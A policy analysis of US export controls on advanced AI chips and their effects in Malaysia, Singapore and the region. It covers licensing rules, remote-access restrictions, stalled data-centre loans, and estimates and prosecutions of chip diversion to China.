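The confusion came from how BIS had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The headquarters test had existed since 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the test, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement in a different part of the regulations. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but left its text in place. Exporters had to work out for themselves whether the headquarters test still applied to those chips.

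Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology policy, argued that it had not, and that Chinese subsidiaries could therefore buy chips legally. Tom's Hardware reported an allegation that the subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way, and suggested that the gap might explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The rise is weak evidence of such purchases, since American cloud companies were also filling data centres there.

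BIS replied that its guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026, for Quartz). Some Trump administration officials privately thought the gap had been real, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tech Times.

BIS has the better legal argument. A promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it, and the requirement stayed in the regulations throughout. BIS had also said in its January 2026 H200 rule that it was keeping a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, which would have made little sense if those buyers no longer needed licences.

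An exporter who read only the May 2025 announcement could have made an honest mistake, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have allowed for this. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) lets genuine data-centre operators that otherwise follow the rules keep using and servicing chips they already have, but only "until further notice". Some data centres already running in Malaysia therefore depend on a concession that the United States could withdraw without consulting Malaysia.

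### The H200 rule of January 2026

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny any application to sell advanced accelerators to China. Such a presumption works partly by discouraging companies from applying. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year once it agreed to consider some chips case by case.

Case-by-case review is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory. BIS set the limits high enough to include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but low enough to exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation:

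| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The rule also caps the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau at half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to such customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap grows with American sales, so it will grow slowly once American customers move on to newer chips.

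The buyer must have procedures to keep military users and organisations on the Entity List from accessing the chips remotely. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS the names of any remote customers that are in China or seven other countries, or have parent companies there. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

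Chips made in Taiwan have to cross the Pacific to be tested in the United States, then cross it again to reach China. They incur a 25% tariff when they arrive in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the government introduced this tariff alongside the rule, for chips within the same performance limits. The government probably collects the money on import because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

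The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule keeps the presumption of denial for H200s sent directly from Taiwan to China and for those sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 licence for Shanghai than for Johor, in Malaysia. Countries like Malaysia gained nothing from the relaxation and may lose Chinese customers who can now hope to install the chips in China.

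Case-by-case review also gives senior officials more influence. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### Approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

The American licences have so far brought few chips into mainland China. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was increasingly the obstacle, because it wanted its companies to rely less on American technology. The US reportedly allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but the companies had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

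Washington had approved ten buyers, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips already counted as being in China. Chinese customs, however, treats Hong Kong as separate from the mainland, and Beijing was withholding permission for large imports.

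Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that is just under 100,000 chips. The estimated stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $15 billion at the same price, so either Nvidia has not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume.

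### The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule

The national caps in the AI Diffusion Rule would have applied even to countries that had no connection with China. The rule's three tiers treated the region's states as follows:

| Tier | Asia-Pacific members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand | No national cap |
| 2 | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, India, Vietnam, the Philippines and most others | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, with exemptions |
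| 3 | China, Macau, North Korea, Myanmar | Presumption of denial |

A cap of 790 million TPP works out at about 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Newer chips would have used up a country's allocation faster. At 36,000 TPP each, about 22,000 B200s would have filled it for all three years. BIS would have presumed approval for applications below the cap and refused those above it.

Two exemptions loosened the caps. A company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allocation. That would have covered nearly every university and hospital in the region, so the cap would have had little effect on countries such as Sri Lanka or Fiji. Data-centre companies that met American security standards could get separate, much larger allocations. By the end of 2027, a company with its head office in a second-tier country could have installed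 the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in each country where it had approval.

The caps mattered most to countries that wanted to host data centres for foreign customers. Fifty thousand H100s, including cooling and other equipment, draw about 70 megawatts, which a single large site in Johor can use. Malaysia could have exceeded that number of chips mainly through companies with American approval, so the US government would have had some control over who built Malaysia's data-centre industry.

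Many governments objected to the ranking. Singapore, which hosts American warships and aircraft, was in the same tier as countries with no security ties to the United States. The rule capped chip exports to 17 of the EU's 27 members but not to the other ten, although all 27 share a single market. American companies also argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

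The system that replaced the Diffusion Rule's caps has no national limits, but it does not guarantee any country a set number of chips. Under the rule, a Malaysian company planning a 20,000-chip data centre could have checked how much of the national allocation was left and expected approval if its order fitted. It now has to apply for a licence, with no published figure for estimating its chances.

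## Renting chips across borders: the US rule of November 2026

Remote access means using chips in another country's data centre over a network, without possessing them. It lets a company train a model on chips it has never owned. For example, an engineer in Hangzhou can send code and data to a data centre in Johor, have the accelerators there train the model, and download the result. The industry calls firms that buy accelerators mainly to rent them out "neoclouds".

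Chinese companies reportedly turned to Southeast Asia to rent AI chips after the United States stopped them from importing the chips directly in 2022 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Such rentals were mostly legal until November 2026.

### Why earlier controls left renting open

Export controls apply when an item crosses a border or changes hands, and a rented chip does neither. In January 2009 BIS said that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS similarly considered that letting foreigners run a program on an American server was not an export if they could not download it.

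These opinions made the headquarters test easy to avoid, because a Malaysian-owned company could buy an H100 without a licence and rent it to Alibaba. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

BIS warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial work. The November 2026 rule also includes statements on whether earlier rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster considers those statements open to challenge. Operators therefore have some reason to worry about contracts they have already completed.

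### Data centres with large Chinese customers

BIS released the rule in mid-November and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning it applies while the public can still comment, here until 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order. The new name does not change which chips need a licence.

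The rule requires a licence to supply controlled chips to some data centres abroad. A supplier needs one if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. In practice these are mostly Chinese companies. The rule does not treat renting itself as an export. The licence requirement also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a reseller.

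Chips already installed can also need a licence, because BIS's regulations define a "transfer" to include a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. If a data centre in Tokyo takes on a large Chinese customer next year, its owner or operator will have to apply for a licence.

BIS will review these applications case by case. It still applies a presumption of denial to sales of such chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, so the company has a better chance of renting H200s in Malaysia than of buying them there.

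The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, it takes far fewer chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

That is 95 ordinary servers with eight H100s each, or 42 with eight B200s each. Including cooling and other equipment, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, a small part of what a large site in Johor uses. The number of chips allowed without a licence will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

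The threshold is low compared with the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. At the working speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 758 H100s would take about 21 years to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and about two and a half months to complete one a hundredth of that size. BIS says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can serve many users. Even so, the rule will apply to Chinese customers who are far from training a leading model.

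Operators cannot get around the threshold simply by dividing a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. A Chinese company could still rent 500 H100s in each of three unconnected data centres, which would be of little use for training one large model but would work well for inference.

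The rule's preamble leaves some doubt about whether to count several Chinese customers in one data centre together. It refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to "an entity". Two unrelated tenants with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if counted together, so a cautious operator will combine their totals.

The exporter also has to find out who the customers are. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly likely, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not disclose its ownership, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value.

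#### Shopping sites and social media

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees next, do not count towards a licence. BIS exempts them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommendations.

The exemption is also the hardest part of the rule to enforce, because the same accelerators can also train a language model. An operator that relies on it needs a way to tell what work its customer is doing, and most customers would object to the operator inspecting their code.

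#### Contracts already running

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. They must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says an operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions".

That threat is weaker than an order to switch the chips off, but still serious for a growing business. A neocloud that cannot buy the next generation of accelerators will lose customers to one that can. The 90-day limit also puts pressure on BIS, because operators will suffer if the agency takes longer to decide.

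### Chips bound for five countries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if the buyer has no Chinese owners or customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that BIS receives monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption does not extend to the separate licence for large Chinese customers. The two requirements combine as follows for a new order of advanced chips:

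| Operator and site | Little or no work for Chinese companies | More than 12 million TPP for Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Johor | No licence, but monthly reports | Licence because of the customers |
| Malaysian company in Johor | Licence because of the location | Licence on both grounds |
| Japanese company in Tokyo | No licence | Licence because of the customers |

The rule also makes it harder for some Asian companies to design their own chips. Foundries and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not a controlled accelerator if its designer comes from a place that needs a licence for AI chips. Those places now include Malaysia and Singapore, so a start-up there may have more trouble getting TSMC to make even a chip that falls outside the controls.

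Governments face penalties as well. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require more licences, or lower their status in the US export control system. It may also put individual companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Its summary does not specify how much smuggling a government would have to overlook before BIS penalised it. Malaysia exports a large volume of electronics to the United States, so import restrictions could cost it far more than its data centres earn.

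### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS calls the data-centre licence "a logical extension of existing controls", and this is the best argument for it. A model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on chips that the developer owns. If the United States has good reason to stop Alibaba from installing 10,000 H100s in Johor, it has much the same reason to stop a local company from installing them on Alibaba's behalf. BIS fears that the resulting models could help design weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

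Renting gives the United States an advantage over selling because an operator can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a chip that has reached Shenzhen is hard to take back. Washington could have allowed large rentals and required operators to report them, and so learned a good deal about what Chinese developers were doing. Case-by-case licensing could still provide this information if BIS approves many applications and attaches reporting conditions. If it approves few, Chinese companies will take their work elsewhere and BIS will lose sight of most of it.

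Southeast Asian operators have more reason to object to the exemption for American companies. If an American firm and a Malaysian firm built identical data centres in Johor, with the same security and no Chinese customers, only the Malaysian firm would need a licence. The American firm could promise customers a delivery date while the Malaysian firm waited for a decision. The rule also covers only chips that leave the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent any number of chips located in Virginia.

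Treating American companies differently can be defended on security grounds, because US officials can inspect their records, fine them and prosecute their managers more easily than they can with a company in Jakarta. But this justifies closer checks on foreign operators more than it justifies an exemption based on nationality. BIS could have offered the same terms to any company that accepted American audits, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for approved data-centre companies.

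Requiring licences for only five countries gives smugglers a reason to use a sixth, which BIS can add to the list only after the chips have gone. An honest Thai company also has to go through the same procedure as a dishonest one. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the selection of countries, the cost of compliance and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule.

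BIS will find enforcement difficult because an inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot see who is using them. One company may own the building, a neocloud may own the servers, and a reseller may hold the contract with the final customer. Each may know only the next company in the chain. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith expects data-centre operators to ask customers who will use the computing power and to require them to report any change, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

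BIS has to enforce the rule but did not write it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that he had never seen this before. The White House may simply have wanted the rule quickly, but applicants can't assume that BIS staff will have the final say on a licence.

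### Stalled loans and unfinished plans

Banks have so far done more than BIS to put the rule into effect. They lend against a data centre's future rent, and a centre without chips earns very little. Some banks had stopped lending before BIS published anything. On 13 November, banking executives said that about half of financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stopped, as Teoh reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Investigations into chip smuggling had already made lenders nervous, so the rule is not the only cause.

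Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of its approved investments in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on the troubled loans in late November. Faisal and 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) summarise Bloomberg's findings. AsiaOne carries a later Reuters report on Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud.

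| Borrower or project | Country | Loan | Reported customers | State of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance and others | Some lenders waiting for further checks |
| Digital Halo | Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba and others | One bank has withdrawn |
| Aolani | Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance and others | Several banks reconsidering |
| Data centre, borrower not named | Thailand | $300 million | Not named | One fund has withdrawn |
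| Zankore | Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | Not named | Search for further lenders stalled, nothing drawn |

Zankore's backers are the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the Finnish company Nokia, and Nvidia. Even with Nvidia's support, the project can't borrow easily until its lenders know whether they can count on the chips reaching Indonesia legally, and what would happen if the US government delayed or withdrew a licence.

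Citigroup and JPMorgan have also added US export terms to the Bridge loan, as Dina reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026). The borrower is responsible for complying with the controls, and a breach could allow the banks to declare a default. Other lenders may ask for proof of a licence before they release money for chips. By then an operator may already be paying for construction and reserved electricity, and it will owe those costs even if it never gets the licence.

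There has been no general withdrawal from the industry. Bloomberg had found no cancelled deals by late November, and Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. But most of that borrowing came before the rule, and Singapore bankers expect loans for accelerators in Southeast Asia to be delayed by six to twelve months.

#### How much of the demand is Chinese?

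Nobody has published a reliable figure for the Chinese share of demand, and estimates vary widely. The French bank Natixis counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several lenders) for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. It ties $3.6 billion of that, or 7.5%, to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. The $3.6 billion must leave out much of the Chinese demand, since Bridge alone is seeking almost twice that amount and has ByteDance as a client.

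At the other extreme, a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. He thought that up to half of the future capacity contracted in Southeast Asia might never be built. He is a single anonymous source, and his figure refers to plans rather than working data centres.

Those plans were probably too optimistic in any case. Malaysia's trade minister said the country's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Total demand in Peninsular Malaysia peaked at about 20,000 megawatts in 2024. The former manager said operators reserved power early to lock in the price, expecting to profit even if they later paid a penalty for not using it. If some of these projects are now cancelled, people will blame the US rule for a few that would have failed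 anyway.

The loss of Chinese business will also be uneven. Many existing data centres run social media and online shopping services, which need fewer advanced chips or may qualify for the recommender exemption. New sites that depend on training models for Chinese developers are much more exposed. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the American measures to reduce demand for AI computing in both old and new data centres, and expects Malaysia to be the worst affected (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026).

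The United States could still soften the rule or give it up in negotiations. BIS released it shortly before a planned meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Washington had already suspended another export rule as part of its trade truce with Beijing. But analysts at S&P Global Ratings think operators and lenders would probably remain cautious even if the rule were withdrawn, because they have seen how far American policy can reach.

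In the meantime, Malaysian operators can apply for licences, keep their Chinese business below the threshold, or lease their halls to American cloud companies. Banks are likely to find American tenants the easiest to accept, because they can bring in chips without waiting for a licence. These tenants would fill the buildings and pay the electricity bills, but Malaysia would depend on American companies for its tenants as well as its chips.

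## Diversion: restricted chips resold to barred buyers

An unlicensed transfer counts as diversion even if the chip never crosses a border, so the common term "smuggling" is too narrow. If a Malaysian company buys H100s and hands them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same town without a licence, it has diverted them.

Chinese companies can also use American chips lawfully. A Malaysian owner may re-export chips to China if it has a licence, and until November 2026 it could usually rent them to a Chinese customer without one. Before the United States restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, China had also legally imported almost $18 billion worth, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips are presumably still running.

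A strong Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips is therefore poor evidence of diversion. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released one in January 2025, American lawmakers singled out Singapore as a possible route for restricted chips. Nvidia billed many sales to companies there, but a Singaporean minister told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The other products billed to Singapore went directly to other countries.

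### How much gets through

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The paper estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips would make up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year at the median estimate, and 1% to 40% across the range.

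CNAS ran a computer simulation of two smuggling routes. On one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. On the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying large volumes from server builders and re-exporting part of them. The simulation repeatedly draws random values for unknowns such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. CNAS took the limits for these values from press reports where it could.

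CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. But sellers may exaggerate or advertise the same chips twice, and CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI compute. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one B200 counts as more than two. In actual chips the median is 466,000. Epoch AI compares its figures with those of CNAS and of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology:

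| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS estimate | 169,000 chips (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 chips (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 chips (110,000–751,000) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

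Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many restricted chips were diverted to China. The first multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The second added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated claims, and then increased it to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000.

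Estimates of total diversion depend most on the share that investigators are assumed to detect. Suppose that 150,000 of the chips in known cases reached China. If investigators detect 80% of diversion, the true total is about 188,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI uses about 25% as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence isn't enough to determine the rate.

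Two of the known cases account for almost 90% of the combined total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through an intermediary. In the indictment, they allege explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, and more vaguely that most of the rest did too. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and Epoch AI acknowledges that no chips may have been diverted there. The only case for which Epoch AI mentions a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s.

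Customs records provide a way to check for diversion without relying on journalists or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $25,000 a chip, the gap would pay for about 128,000 H100s. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent, so a Malaysian-built server that reaches China through Hong Kong can appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have held no restricted chips.

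All these figures cover only hardware that physically entered China. They rightly exclude rented chips, but they also exclude chips diverted to Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia. Diversion has probably involved hundreds of thousands of chips. Apart from the customs gap for Malaysia, though, the estimates don't show how many passed through any one country, which is what a government accused of tolerating diversion would most want to know.

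### The Singapore server prosecutions

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers it believed might contain Nvidia chips. By 13 November 2026, it had charged five people and six companies. Its investigation began with an anonymous tip, not an American request.

The alleged crime is lying to suppliers. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that executives of the Aperia group in Singapore are accused of telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The man behind a second firm, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. Preliminary investigations found that servers went on to Malaysia, but their final destination is less clear.

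Prosecutors have valued the transactions at $390 million, which Epoch AI converts into roughly 15,600 H100s. The fifth defendant faces 41 money-laundering charges over 917 servers that two companies linked to him allegedly bought from Aperia. At eight chips per server, the servers would hold 7,336 chips. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

Prosecutors have not yet proved any of this in court. Even convictions would establish only that the buyers lied, not that any chips reached China.

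### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit.

News reports often conflate this with a separate allegation. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes claims that Megaspeed funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. If Megaspeed kept the chips and rented them out, most of that business was probably legal at the time. If it shipped them to China, or was secretly Chinese-owned, it needed licences. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

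The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

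Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. A year later, the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*). They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the case began.

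In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers were sent from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said they might contain Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. Investigators were trying to establish whether Malaysia was the final destination.

On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Two of them, MSFusion and Speedmatrix, are Malaysian. Speedmatrix is the Megaspeed subsidiary that reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in Johor. BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, although it is an Indonesian company. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion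 had occurred.

BIS can list a company on far less evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. Within a day of the listing, Malaysia was preparing to advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Speedmatrix could therefore lose its premises before anyone has shown that it broke a law.

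### What Malaysia and Singapore have done

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The requirement is based on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires traders to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping goods they know or suspect will be misused.

The permit covers chips leaving Malaysia, but not their use inside the country. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix because he could not see what law would apply if it had bought chips for its own data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he is considering a new law that would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of accelerators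 being brought in.

With those figures, Malaysian inspectors could compare the chips a company had imported with those in its data halls. The same comparison revealed the gap at Megaspeed, but Malaysia has so far had to rely on Nvidia and the Americans to make it. The day after Johari spoke, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had been re-exported and, if so, whether that was legal.

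Singapore's government says it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", though it expects companies to take them into account. Its police and customs officers instead look for breaches of Singaporean law, such as a false declaration or a lie to a supplier. A dealer who resold chips to China without deceiving anyone might break American law but not Singaporean law.

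Both governments work with Washington, and so does Indonesia, whose officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI requested. They found server racks without processors, which suggests the chips were never installed there. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that Singapore's minister for digital development discussed Megaspeed in Washington on 12 and 13 November, and that the two sides agreed to keep talking.

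Singapore complains that it gives the United States more help than it gets. It wanted records from Supermicro to compare with buyers' declarations, but found the company uncooperative. It has asked American authorities several times since July 2025 to intervene, and says it has received little help. It also says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the joint inspection, when the Commerce Department had already been investigating for at least six months.

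### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. In the usual design, a trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

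maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres from that server. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China.

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, because the network may just be busy. A chip that never replies may be in Shenzhen or may be switched off, but an owner with 5,000 silent chips would have to account for them. The method would have narrowed down the Megaspeed question quickly. It would not help with renting, since a chip in Johor replies the same way whoever is using it.

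The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and which has a House version. It would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting six months after it became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. BIS may not need the bill to require location checks. CNAS suggested that BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of export licences. Most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore now need a licence, so BIS could start with them.

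Chip companies are wary of anything that buyers might take for a tracking device. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. Nvidia has since built location software, but its use is optional. A host government has less to fear from the technology than Nvidia does. A signed record of where its chips are would give an honest Malaysian operator evidence to show a bank or a licensing officer at little cost.

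### Could the host states stop it?

American officials increasingly treat diversion as something that host governments permit. The November 2026 rule threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with trade penalties. The rule implies that Malaysia and Singapore could stop diversion if they wanted to.

This argument has considerable merit for large cases. A front company that buys tens of thousands of accelerators needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, or must explain why it doesn't. Malaysia had only 55 data centres in operation in November 2026, so a small team of inspectors could visit them all in a year. Malaysia also moved quickly when it chose to. On 12 November its minister saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix, but twelve days later his government was telling data centres to shut the company out.

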